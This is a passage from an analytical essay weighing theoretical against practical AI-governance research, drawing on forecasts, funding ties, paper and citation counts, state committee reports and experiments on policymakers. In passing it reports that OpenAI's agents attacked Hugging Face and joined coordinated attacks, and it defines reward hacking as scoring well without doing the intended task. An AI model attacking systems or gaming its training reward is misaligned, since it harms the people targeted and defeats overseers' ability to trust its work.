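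Bengio writes that years or even decades ago, AI researchers predicted most of the harms now appearing. That is some evidence that theory can identify dangers early, but he doesn't say how many predicted harms failed to appear, and a field that predicts enough dangers will be right about some of them. A fairer test would be to record predictions in advance and score them all, as the AI Futures Project did with its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures of progress had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The exercise mainly tested predictions about the speed of progress, but researchers could score theories about danger in the same way.

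Theory has less of an advantage when a harm is already under way, because the company responsible often learns of it first. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice lung disease because their own employees were getting it. In the late 1970s Exxon produced accurate forecasts of global warming. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that in both cases the companies chose not to disclose their findings. The public had good reason to suspect harm once independent evidence accumulated, but it had lacked the companies' data for decades.

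An accurate warning may also fail to persuade the people who most need it. Bengio admits that he long played down his colleagues' arguments that they were building something unsafe, because he wanted to continue the work he loved. He changed his mind after ChatGPT came out. If a leading AI scientist discounted the theory until he saw a product, a minister with no technical training may need at least as much evidence.

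### Independence from companies and governments

Researchers who depend on a company for money or data have a reason to avoid questions that might hurt it. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compare technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's, and argue that this funding influences which questions scientists ask. This influence doesn't require dishonesty. As Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain, a company can choose scientists whose methods and interests already suit it, fund them and leave them alone. Those scientists then publish more, win promotion and review other people's work. A company can also pay for good research on other causes of a harm its products contribute to, as Coca-Cola has done by funding extensive research on the link between obesity and lack of exercise.

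Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, looked for such a pattern in 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of the articles, at least one author had recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through employment, funding or collaboration. The frequency of ties varied with subject matter. They were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and sparse in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves.

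The study doesn't prove that the companies steered researchers away from studying platforms. Researchers may have studied users because companies shared data about users but not information about their algorithms. In that case, access would still have shaped the research questions, even if no company intended it.

These findings concern social media, and the evidence on AI is less direct. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the papers are also more insular and more biased towards recent work, but that doesn't show whether their authors avoid awkward questions. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to evidence that industry already affects the focus of safety research. It recommends that universities take on questions too speculative or long-term to appeal to shareholders.

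In October 2026 Bengio went further and asked people who prioritise safety to leave the companies that build the most advanced AI. He argues that safety work inside these companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main aim of making the next model easier to release. He acknowledges that employees have a good reason to stay, because they have far more information and resources than the public. He was also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. LawZero has no shareholders, but it does have to satisfy the Canadian and German governments, which had just committed more than $200 million to it.

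The case for staying at an AI company is that insiders can act on what they learn and help outsiders learn it too. Maria Curi reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026) that elite researchers were reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic from within. When METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI systems, investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Tomek Korbak was its technical contact inside OpenAI. The company later dismissed Korbak, Wang and another safety researcher, Mikita Balesni. Korbak and colleagues maintain that they acted within the company's norms, and write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They still want OpenAI to work with outside safety groups, because they think the people closest to the risks and the people independent of the company need each other. Some of the experts interviewed for *Studying People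 to Study AI* (2026) doubted the neutrality of research by companies but valued the companies' data on how people use AI.

All this supports independence more than it supports theory. Benton left Anthropic to do practical assessments at METR, and LawZero is trying to build a working system. An advantage of theory is that a philosopher or mathematician can often do it without a company's data or permission. But someone who knows little about how companies work may also be more likely to design rules that don't fit real ones, which is the mistake GCRI warns against.

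Closeness to governments could narrow research as well. An adviser who depends on a minister's invitations has a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects, and Groves's control of nuclear information shows how one official can mislead others when few people can check. However, the social media study measured only ties to companies, so it provides no estimate of the effect of government ties.

### Research with no obvious user

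Theoretical research may also be worth doing because nobody knows which ideas a future decision will require. Dafoe describes several ways AI might develop. If a single system is likely to become vastly more capable than people, it makes sense to concentrate on the companies most likely to build it. If AI turns out to be more like steam power or electricity, its worst effects may come through war, inequality or surveillance, and governments will need experts on those subjects. For example, AI that analyses satellite images could make it easier to find an enemy's nuclear weapons, which might tempt a country to strike first. Dafoe can't tell which of these possibilities will matter most, so he recommends a broad portfolio of research.

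Some harms have no obvious decision-maker. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, new forms of warfare and climate change, and it is hard to name one person who could have prevented any of these by being more careful. Dafoe calls such dangers structural risks. A researcher who starts by asking what a particular official can do might miss them, because someone first has to work out how the harm arises and who could affect it. Such a problem may be too broad for a single agency's research programme, but a government could still act on the findings later.

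Unpredictability is a weak argument for any particular project, though. Practical studies can have unexpected uses too, and a funder who took the argument literally would have to pay for everything. Dafoe acknowledges that a broad portfolio makes it harder to set priorities, because more subjects have some claim to support. It is also easy to remember the abstract ideas that proved useful and forget the many that didn't, so a list of famous successes is poor evidence of how likely the next idea is to be useful.

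### Comparing two studies

A simple formula makes it easier to see where the two sides disagree. The value *V* of a study's answer is roughly

*V* = *a* × *r* × *c* × *B*

where *a* is the chance that the study finds an answer, *r* is the chance that the answer reaches a decision-maker in time, *c* is the chance that it then changes the decision, and *B* is the benefit of the change.

The following numbers are invented. A practical study of how companies should report AI accidents has a 70% chance of finding an answer, a 40% chance of getting it to the right official in time, and a 20% chance of then changing the official's decision. If changing the decision has a benefit of 1 unit, the study's expected benefit is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.056. A theoretical study of what it means for people to control an AI system has a 20% chance of finding an answer, a 10% chance of getting it to anyone in time,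 and a 50% chance of then changing the decision, because it might alter how the official sees the whole problem. If that change has a benefit of *B* units, the study's expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × *B* = 0.01*B*, which is greater than the practical study's only if *B* is more than 5.6.

Whether that is likely depends on what the practical study is about. Preventing an AI takeover could easily be worth more than 5.6 times as much as a better accident form. But a practical study of how to halt a dangerous training run might help prevent the same takeover, and then *B* might be similar for both. If a policy analyst turned the theory into a short briefing and doubled its chance of reaching an official, *B* would only have to exceed 2.8.

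The formula leaves out the by-products that Dafoe considers most important. If they make up 80% of the value of both studies, both totals are five times as large and the threshold remains 5.6. By-products favour theory only if theoretical work produces more of them, but a small difference could be enough. If the theoretical study's by-products were worth 0.05 more than the practical study's, the theoretical study would be worth more overall whenever *B* exceeded 0.6. Much of the dispute could therefore depend on which kind of work trains better advisers, which Dafoe's estimate doesn't cover.

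A funder can also support many theoretical studies without knowing which will succeed. In the example, each study has a 1% chance of changing a decision. If the funder supports 100 of them and their outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one changes a decision is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The outcomes are not independent, however, if all the studies could miss the same deadline.

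### Short forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project think that deadline may be close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress a lot. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without it. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because AI was helping.

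If they are right, the main disadvantage of slow research is a lower *r*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the practical study takes six months and the theoretical one three years. The chance that the decision is still open is 90% after six months and 20% after three years. The practical study's *r* falls from 0.4 to 0.36, and the theoretical study's from 0.1 to 0.02. The theoretical study is now the better choice only if *B* exceeds about 25.

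| Situation | *r*, practical study | *r*, theoretical study | *B* needed for theory to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 0.40 | 0.10 | 5.6 |
| Short forecast is right | 0.36 | 0.02 | 25.2 |
| Equal chance of either | 0.38 | 0.06 | 8.9 |

Defenders of theory can point out that the forecast might be wrong. The last row of the table shows that an even chance of a short deadline raises the threshold much less than certainty does, because the slow study keeps most of its value if there turns out to be time. The AI Futures Project's own forecasts have changed a good deal. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, reported only slightly shorter timelines. The sharp change came less than three months later, after METR's estimate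 implied a speed-up that had less than a 4% chance under even the group's most aggressive model.

The November update, which was published quickly, warns that it might contain modelling errors but describes these as very unlikely to affect the main conclusions. Other forecasters disagree about how much time is left. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6–12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

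Another reply is to make more time. Bengio says LawZero lacks time and people, and he wants the companies to slow down. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. A long enough pause would restore much of the value of slow research, and researchers would then need something useful to do with the time. But somebody has to persuade governments or companies to pause first, so on this view advocacy and practical policy work are more urgent than theory. AI might also speed up theoretical research, since the forecast is about AI that does research. A study that used to take three years could then take a few months, although officials would still need time to understand and act on it.

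Dafoe's field-building model provides a different defence. Officials facing a sudden crisis can't wait for a new generation of experts, so they will rely on people who have already spent years thinking about the problem. Past theoretical research may therefore be especially valuable when time is short. This argument is weaker for new doctorates, because someone who starts one in late 2026 may still be a student when officials have to decide.

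## What researchers publish and what governments write about

Counts of documents and citations can partly test Frazier's complaint that academics neglect the problems lawmakers face. Several teams have sorted papers or government documents by subject, and others have traced citations from policy documents to research.

### Papers on AI after its release

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and three colleagues, draws on 9,439 papers about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The papers come from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

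To find papers on safety and reliability, the team first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias", "testing" and "oversight". About half the papers contained at least one. A language model then checked whether those papers were about safety or reliability and rejected most of them, leaving 1,178. A model also placed each paper in one of eight categories, such as alignment, testing and evaluation, or ethics and bias. Because each paper could be in only one category, several papers on chatbots that flatter or persuade their users were placed under alignment instead of risks after release, and the team had to count them separately.

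Many papers have authors at several institutions, so the team divided the credit. If two of a paper's ten authors worked at Stanford, Stanford received 0.2 of a paper. By this method, the universities produced 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527. The remaining credit went to co-authors at other institutions.

Safety and reliability papers make up 12% of the university papers in the study (438 of 3,578) and 17% of the company papers (255 of 1,527). One table also has a row called "All Generative AI", with 3,140 university papers and 1,272 company papers. Despite its name, that row must leave out the safety papers, because adding them to it gives the study's full totals. Dividing by the numbers in that row would wrongly give 14% and 20%.

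The study's best-known percentages come from a different search. The team looked through all the papers, whether or not they were about safety, for words connected with eight sensitive uses and problems:

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts | 28 | 24 |
| Behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 |
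| Commerce, such as advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

The researchers put the totals at 217 university papers and 67 company papers, or 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers. These totals are slightly less than the sums of the columns, probably because of rounding or papers that fit two subjects.

These percentages depend heavily on the choice of keywords. A paper counted as medical if it mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so the search could miss one about patients or diagnosis. CeSIA's search of UN submissions for exact words had the same weakness. Other keywords were too broad. The behaviour group included "reward hacking", which usually means that a model scores well in training without doing the intended task, and need not involve a user. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones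 were about safety, so most of the papers in those rows weren't studies of risk.

The percentage also depends on which papers are counted. Many papers on generative AI are about making models work better and wouldn't be expected to discuss subjects such as hospitals. If the safety percentages apply to the counts in the table, about 114 of the 693 safety and reliability papers (16%) touched on one of the eight subjects. In a separate check, language models judged that 15–35% of the papers on testing dealt substantively with problems after release. The researchers' summary, AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), states that "only 4% of generative AI papers address real-world deployment impacts". But the 4% figure is for the companies' papers only, and a keyword search for eight subjects can't support a claim about real-world impacts in general.

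The team found no papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, and only four on the moderation and filtering that companies apply to nearly every product. Relative to their total output, companies wrote about twice as much as universities about accuracy but only about a third as much about misinformation, possibly because customers notice when a product gets facts wrong, while misinformation mostly harms other people. However, Google DeepMind produced 63% of the company papers, so the company figures mainly describe one employer.

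Universities published little about the uses of AI that Frazier wants them to study. This gives his argument some support, but it doesn't show that universities were speculating instead. Most company research on safety concerned alignment or testing, which usually happen before release. A test before release can inform an executive's decision about whether to release the model, so it is decision-oriented research even if it doesn't study customers.

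The count also leaves out research published elsewhere. In *Implementing AI Governance*, Khan, Minkkinen and colleagues (2026) compared academic work on how organisations govern AI with "grey literature", meaning reports published outside academic journals. The academic work tended to emphasise principles and controls before deployment, while the grey literature more often covered practical controls and oversight afterwards. Some of the apparent gap in research may therefore be a division of labour between academics and practitioners.

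Strauss and his co-authors blame the gap on commercial incentives and on a philosophy that puts speculative future dangers ahead of present ones, but counts of papers can't establish either cause. Companies may also study deployment without publishing the results. DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss's team cites reporting that the company may have held papers back for competitive reasons.

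What companies choose to publish matters more than the number of their papers suggests. Their papers had an average of 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. But a few famous papers can skew such averages. The researchers noticed that their data seemed to omit an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations, nearly three-quarters as many as they recorded for all of OpenAI's other work combined.

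### Access to company records

Outsiders have trouble studying AI systems after release because companies hold most of the evidence. A company can record what users ask, where its system fails and how long people keep using it. Independent researchers mostly rely on press reports of incidents or whatever chat logs become public. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* describes keeping this evidence secret as economically rational, because detailed records could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation and expose the company to lawsuits.

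This may explain part of the academic interest in theory and in laboratory tests. But people with access to data also need a reason to publish their findings. Companies already have the records, and they published proportionally less than universities on the eight subjects.

Strauss and his colleagues propose a reporting system like the one for trades in financial markets. For high-risk uses, companies would provide three kinds of data: logs of events, with statistical noise added to protect users' privacy; traces of what the system did at each step; and records of each model's version, training methods and known limitations. A researcher could then connect a pattern of harm to the version of the model that caused it.

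Verified academics would receive limited samples of the data, and accredited auditors could see more if they signed confidentiality agreements. Regulators could subpoena records. Companies that shared data and researchers who examined it would have some protection from lawsuits.

The researchers compare this to the American rule that banks must report suspicious transactions. Banks send those reports to a government agency, so the rule is a good precedent for making companies tell a regulator about problems. It is a poor precedent for sharing records with universities, because the law forbids banks to reveal that a report exists.

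The team expects little extra work for companies, because companies already use software that stores such records in standard formats. That may be true of the engineering, but a company would also have to pay lawyers and privacy staff to decide what it could release, and the people whose conversations were in the logs might object. The team also says that the companies with the best data have the least incentive to study harm in public, so a legislature or regulator would probably have to require the system. GCRI's test is whether a solution makes sense to the people who would have to adopt it, and the proposal passes that test more easily for regulators than for companies.

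Researchers can also negotiate access one company at a time, as METR did when it used non-public evidence to assess Anthropic's claims about risk. This can produce results sooner, but the company decides who gets access. Better records would mostly help with harms that have already begun. Researchers could use them to check whether a chatbot was encouraging dependence, for example, but might learn little about a future system that behaved differently.

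### What state committees worried about

Government documents show which risks officials had in mind. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied the committees that American states set up to advise them on AI. They ran up to 64 web searches for each state and found committees in 31 states, 18 of which had published reports.

The researchers compared these reports with the AI Risk Repository, a list that a team at MIT compiled from 65 research documents. It sorts more than 700 risks under 24 headings. One researcher matched the risks in the reports to these headings and discussed difficult cases with colleagues. A passing mention counted if it described a danger, such as a warning that personal data might leak, but a statement that data privacy is important did not.

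| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |

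The paper gives the share for cyberattacks and weapons as 16% in its table and 13% in its text. The table is probably right, because three of 18 reports would be just under 17%, and no whole number of reports comes to 13%.

With only 18 reports, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, and the researchers used a fairly lenient cut-off for highlighting them. The difference in the first row is much harder to explain by chance. If each committee had a 48% chance of mentioning AI with goals of its own, the probability that all 18 would leave it out would be 0.52¹⁸, or less than one in 100,000.

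The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. The MIT team chose documents that classified the risks of AI, so those documents covered many risks. A state committee might have had to advise on jobs, schools and government software in a few pages. A random sample of AI papers would probably have mentioned far fewer risks than the repository did.

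Committees may also have reasonably assumed that the federal government would deal with some dangers, such as weapons, because states don't run the country's defence. But states can act on severe risks, as California later did when it passed SB-53, its law on safety frameworks. The California report in the study dates from 2023 and concerns generative AI. The 18 reports don't include the draft that a separate state working group on the most advanced models published in March 2025. One committee's report is therefore a poor guide to everything a state government knows or will do.

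The committees also wrote more about benefits than risks. The researchers gave each of the 18 reports 0, 1 or 2 points for how fully it discussed the benefits of AI in each of nine areas, and did the same for risks, so benefits and risks could each score up to 36 in an area. Benefits scored 30 and risks 21 for government services, and 23 and 17 for health. No committee mentioned any risk in agriculture. This partly reflects the committees' goals. Eleven reports gave economic growth as a reason for the committee's work, ten gave better government services, and fifteen gave responsible governance.

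The choice of advisers may also have influenced what New Jersey's committee wrote. The committee consulted 35 outside people, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. The study can't show that they had an influence, since the researchers didn't interview any officials.

Many of the recommendations were vague. Georgia's committee, for example, urged legislators to keep monitoring and updating the law but didn't say which laws to change or how. Colorado's committee wanted a more precise definition of the "consequential decisions" that the state's law covered, and Oregon's had to find definitions of AI terms that legislators could use, as part of its task. Defining terms is conceptual work, and these officials wanted it for a practical purpose. That fits the defence of theory better than the complaint that concepts are a distraction, although legislators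 need definitions that courts can apply, which may not be the ones philosophers would choose.

A mismatch between what researchers and governments emphasize could mean that researchers exaggerate a danger or that officials overlook it, and only evidence about the danger itself can settle the question. In the case of AI that acts against people's wishes, the incidents of 2026 suggest that the committees overlooked something important. But their emphasis on unequal performance may correct the research, since states run many of the services in which a biased system could do harm.

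### A larger collection of laws and policies

Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, attempted a similar comparison for more than 950 documents from AGORA, a collection of AI laws, regulations and standards that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains. According to CSET, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest.

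The most common risks in this pilot were governance failure, attacks on AI systems and lack of transparency. Among the least common were the welfare of AI systems, risks from several AI systems interacting, and people placing less value on human work and culture. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) expanded the collection to more than 1,000 documents and also found little about environmental harm or the concentration of power, two subjects that only 16% of the state reports had raised.

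The MIT AI Risk Initiative later warned that the language model had misapplied the category "governance failure", so that category's high ranking is unusable. The model also tended to count a document as covering a risk whenever it contained governance language. According to the initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, a systematic check of the classifications was still under way in 2026. The broad contrast between common and rare subjects is probably more reliable than the exact order.

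Most of the documents are American, and many are federal proposals that never became law. A subject can therefore rank highly because members of Congress keep introducing bills about it. The ranking is a better guide to what politicians want to be seen working on than to what they regulate.

A gap in coverage isn't automatically a good research topic. Hotels, restaurants and real estate were among the least covered sectors, and perhaps they need little coverage. Comparing researchers' and officials' lists also would not have revealed the problem of interacting AI systems, because both groups had mostly neglected it. Risks from these interactions were rare in the government documents, absent from the state reports and present in only 3% of the repository's research documents. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took part in what Bengio described to the UN Security Council as coordinated attacks.

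### Following citations into policy

Another method is to look for research in the footnotes of policy documents. Overton, a database that started in 2019, collects documents written mainly for or by policymakers. Its software finds text that looks like a reference, extracts details such as the title and year, and looks for a match in Crossref, a register of academic publications, to find the paper's DOI, a permanent identifying code. It is designed to avoid false matches, even if it misses some real ones. It works less well for references in languages such as Japanese and Chinese, and for publications without a DOI.

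*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 7.7% of 17.5 million Overton documents cited any research. The figure was 4.7% for governments, 20.9% for intergovernmental organisations and 31% for think tanks. Documents on health and the economy cited research relatively often, and those on law relatively rarely.

The proportion of papers that receive such a citation is also small. Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2022), in *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?*, matched Overton's references with Scopus, a large index of academic work, and found that about 5% of the papers with a DOI were cited in at least one policy document.

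For comparison, policy documents had cited 1.2% of 191,276 climate papers in the Altmetric database, more than twice the rate for papers in general, which was less than 0.5%. These figures are not directly comparable with Overton's 5%, because Altmetric finds fewer citations. Although governments had discussed climate change for decades, Altmetric found no policy citation for nearly 99% of the climate papers.

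The uncited 99% of the work may still have been useful. Bornmann and colleagues argue that citations become rarer as a document gets closer to a decision. A scientific assessment may have thousands of references, but an adviser who turns it into a short brief often removes them, and the law that follows usually has none. They also think policymakers shouldn't normally rely on a single original study, because its result may depend too much on its data and methods. On this view, a paper can be useful by contributing to a review that officials read.

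A citation can also exaggerate a paper's influence. An official may use a finding to make a decision, absorb an idea gradually, or look for a paper to support a decision already made, and the citation can look the same in all three cases. In the climate data, 17 organisations on a list of alleged sources of misinformation produced 99 documents that cited 6,507 papers. Many of the researchers cited would presumably not want to count this as success. Because Overton includes think tanks, a paper on AI could also get a policy citation from a colleague at another institute without any official having read it.

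An equivalent figure for AI risk would have to come from the same database and years as its base rate. If Overton's general rate applied to the 1,178 safety and reliability papers, about 59 would have a policy citation. A lower number wouldn't necessarily mean that officials had ignored the field, because policy documents cite relatively little computer science and much writing on AI risk appears in online posts and reports that may have no DOI. It would be more informative to exclude citations from think tanks and read the passage around each remaining citation to see how officials used the paper.

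Such a count might also come too soon. Overton's policy documents cited papers that were 6.7 years old on average, or 5.8 years old in documents on climate change. At the overall average, a typical citation of a paper from early 2025 would appear in late 2031, several years after the AI Futures Project expects AI to outperform the best human researchers. Officials can move faster when they have to, and they drew heavily on very recent work during the COVID-19 pandemic.

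## Experiments on legislators and the public

A randomised experiment can give better evidence than a citation of whether a paper changed an official's decision. If officials are chosen at random to receive the research and later differ from the others by more than luck would explain, the research probably caused the difference. Political scientists have run several such experiments on people in office, but few concern AI.

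### Emails about AI policy

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes a field experiment, which randomly assigns treatments to people in their ordinary setting. In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. The emails offered material on AI and invited the offices to a webinar that December.

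Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. Two told a story, two gave expert information with a fact sheet, and two were controls that gave some background on the think tank and a link to its website. Within each pair, one email emphasised economic and technological competition and the other ethics and social effects. Schiff and Schiff give two examples of the stories, one about growing competition between the United States and China and one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

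The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on the links, registrations for the webinar and attendance. Engagement was 28% higher with expert information than with the control emails, and 34% higher with stories. These are relative increases, so if 5% of the control offices had engaged, the rates would have been 6.4% for expert information and 6.7% for stories. With equal groups of about 2,430 offices, that would mean 122 engaged offices in the control group, 156 with expert information and 163 with stories. A gap of seven offices between the last two could easily be luck, and Schiff and Schiff treat the two approaches as equally effective. Some of the advantage over the control emails may also have come from the links themselves, since an aide has less reason to open an organisation's website than a story about a wrongful arrest.

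A click shows that somebody in the office was curious. That person might have been an intern, and might have closed the page at once or disagreed with it. Attending a webinar takes more effort than clicking, but neither commits anyone to a position. To change a vote, the information would have to reach the legislator, apply to a particular bill, and outweigh what party leaders and constituents wanted.

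The experiment somewhat supports the case for more advocacy, because a good story attracted as much interest as a fact sheet. But someone still had to establish what had happened to Williams and why. Legislators in both parties were as interested in ethics as in competition. The experiment did not test warnings about extinction, so it is unclear how the same offices would have responded to one.

Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to engage, which suggests that researchers may gain the most if they contact legislators before their state acts. Legislatures with more staff and resources also engaged more. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in this, because the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most.

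Both the politics of AI and the way officials look things up have changed since 2021. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) used a survey of state legislators and case studies of bills to examine how an issue that had looked bipartisan became divisive. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reported on a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, in which 27% said AI informed their views on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier. That puts AI level with experts and web searches. A think tank repeating the experiment today would be competing with chatbots that could summarise its fact sheet, or a rival's, in seconds.

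### Briefings before a vote

Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, measured something closer to a decision. He worked with the Veterans Caucus of an unnamed American state legislature. A caucus staffer met legislators one at a time and briefed each on four bills, chosen at random from sixteen. The staffer explained the problem, the cost and the proposed change in the law, but did not discuss which politicians or interest groups supported the bill.

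The bills were mostly modest. One concerned students who lost a state scholarship because military training courses put them over a credit limit. The bill would have exempted those courses, at a cost of at least $200,000 a year. The staffer's handout on it described the current law, the problem, the solution and the cost.

Zelizer's dissertation, *Legislating while Learning* (2018), gives detailed results for 76 legislators and 16 bills, which make 1,216 legislator-bill pairs. Legislators cosponsored the bill in 74 of the 912 pairs without a briefing (8.1%) and 41 of the 304 with one (13.5%). That increase of 5.4 percentage points is about 16 extra signatures. Cosponsorship is a public commitment, so it is much better evidence of influence than a click, but it doesn't mean the bill will become law. Only six of the 16 bills reached the floor, and Zelizer thinks the others typically failed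 because of their cost.

One bill had a drafting error serious enough that powerful lobbyists opposed it. About 76% of the legislators who had attended a briefing on the bill voted for it, compared with about 93% of those who had not. The sponsor had corrected the error before the vote, so some legislators may have been reacting to a flaw that no longer existed. Zelizer picked out this bill after the fact, and only about 20 legislators had heard the briefing, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The result still suggests that researchers can influence a legislature by finding mistakes in a bill as well as by proposing one, and that they should tell people when the mistake has been fixed.

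The briefings mainly persuaded legislators who already tended to cosponsor the same colleague's other bills. Those who seldom did so hardly changed, so the gap widened. If AI policy works the same way, better research may strengthen the support of sympathetic legislators without persuading the rest.

### One sentence from the experts

Lee presented policymakers with much less research, on more divisive subjects. For *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021), he surveyed 690 state and local policymakers, including some legislative staff. Some of them, chosen at random, read one sentence about what university experts had concluded on needle exchanges, genetically modified food or rent control before giving their views. The rest gave their views first, then read the sentence and answered again. Lee could therefore compare the two groups' answers, and also the second group's answers before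 and after reading.

Lee reports the results on scales from 0 to 1, on which a higher number means closer agreement with the experts:

| Experts' conclusion | Change in estimate of how many experts agree | Change in policy view, between groups | Change in policy view, same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle exchanges do not increase drug use | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Genetically modified food is safe to eat | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
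| Rent control does not make affordable housing more available overall | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The 0.09 for rent control is about half a step on a seven-point scale from strong support to strong opposition. The 0.04 for needle exchanges is small enough to be due to chance. The changes in the first column are less impressive than they look, because Lee had just told these people what experts thought.

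On average, policymakers in both parties moved towards the evidence, even when it was awkward for their own side. But by a simpler measure, the share who agreed with the economists on rent control, Democrats moved less than Republicans, even though more of them had room to change their minds. The sentence raised agreement by about 21 percentage points among Republicans, from 49%, and by only 5 points among Democrats, from 13%. Lee accepts that his results don't rule out partisan bias. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, found the published study nearly perfectly replicable.

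Newer experiments that give policymakers research on AI are hard to find. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a more recent experiment on a topic other than AI, conducted with local officials across the United States, which again found that strong evidence can shift attitudes.

### Tax letters in Brazil

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested whether research changes what governments do. At a 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected Brazilian mayors, they invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue by sending people letters reminding them to pay their taxes. Another 937 mayors at the convention received no invitation. An experienced local presenter explained the experimental findings, showed the mayors a template and listed the features of an effective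 letter, such as the deadline and a statement that most people pay on time. In one study from Peru, a plain reminder had raised compliance by 10%, and a letter with that statement had raised it by 20%.

The team telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. About 32% of those in the control group used reminders. Among mayors who came because of the invitation, attending the session raised the use of reminders by about 10 percentage points. Only 37.9% of those invited attended, so the average increase across everyone invited was about 4 points. The 10-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 21 points.

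Mayors who attended had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters worked, and so did their tax officials, who had apparently learned from them. But something other than the evidence may have persuaded the mayors. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some may only have learned that the policy existed, and that a recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well. They also point out that the letters were cheap and easy to introduce, and that the mayors heard about them at an event run by an organisation they trusted.

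### How much a ready-made remedy matters

In both experiments that changed what officials did, the officials received something ready to use. The mayors had a template for the letter and the power to send it, and the legislators had a drafted bill to which they only needed to add their names. This fits GCRI's advice to develop solutions that work under the conditions decision-makers face, but it doesn't prove the advice right, because neither experiment gave some officials the remedy and others only the research behind it. To separate the effect of the remedy from that of the research, researchers could tell one group of mayors that many people forget to pay their taxes, give a second group the evidence on letters as well, and give a third group the template too.

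A separate experiment by Hjort and colleagues suggests that research showing only that a policy works can also lead officials to seek advice on how to carry it out. The researchers gave 764 officials from 579 Brazilian municipalities lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. The officials could give some up to learn the result of a study on programmes for young children, and on average they gave up the equivalent of about $36. Those whom the results made more optimistic about the programmes were then willing to pay more for practical advice on how to run one.

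The officials preferred large studies to small ones, but not by as much as they should have. One study covered the whole United States and had about 38 times as many participants as another from Michigan. Under a simple model of rational learning, officials should have given it about 38 times as much weight, relative to their existing opinions, as the Michigan study. They gave it about five times as much. About a quarter of the officials didn't change their estimates at all. They were no more interested in studies from developing countries than in studies from the United States, though Hjort and colleagues could not offer them one from Brazil.

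### Why an AI catastrophe is different from a late tax payment

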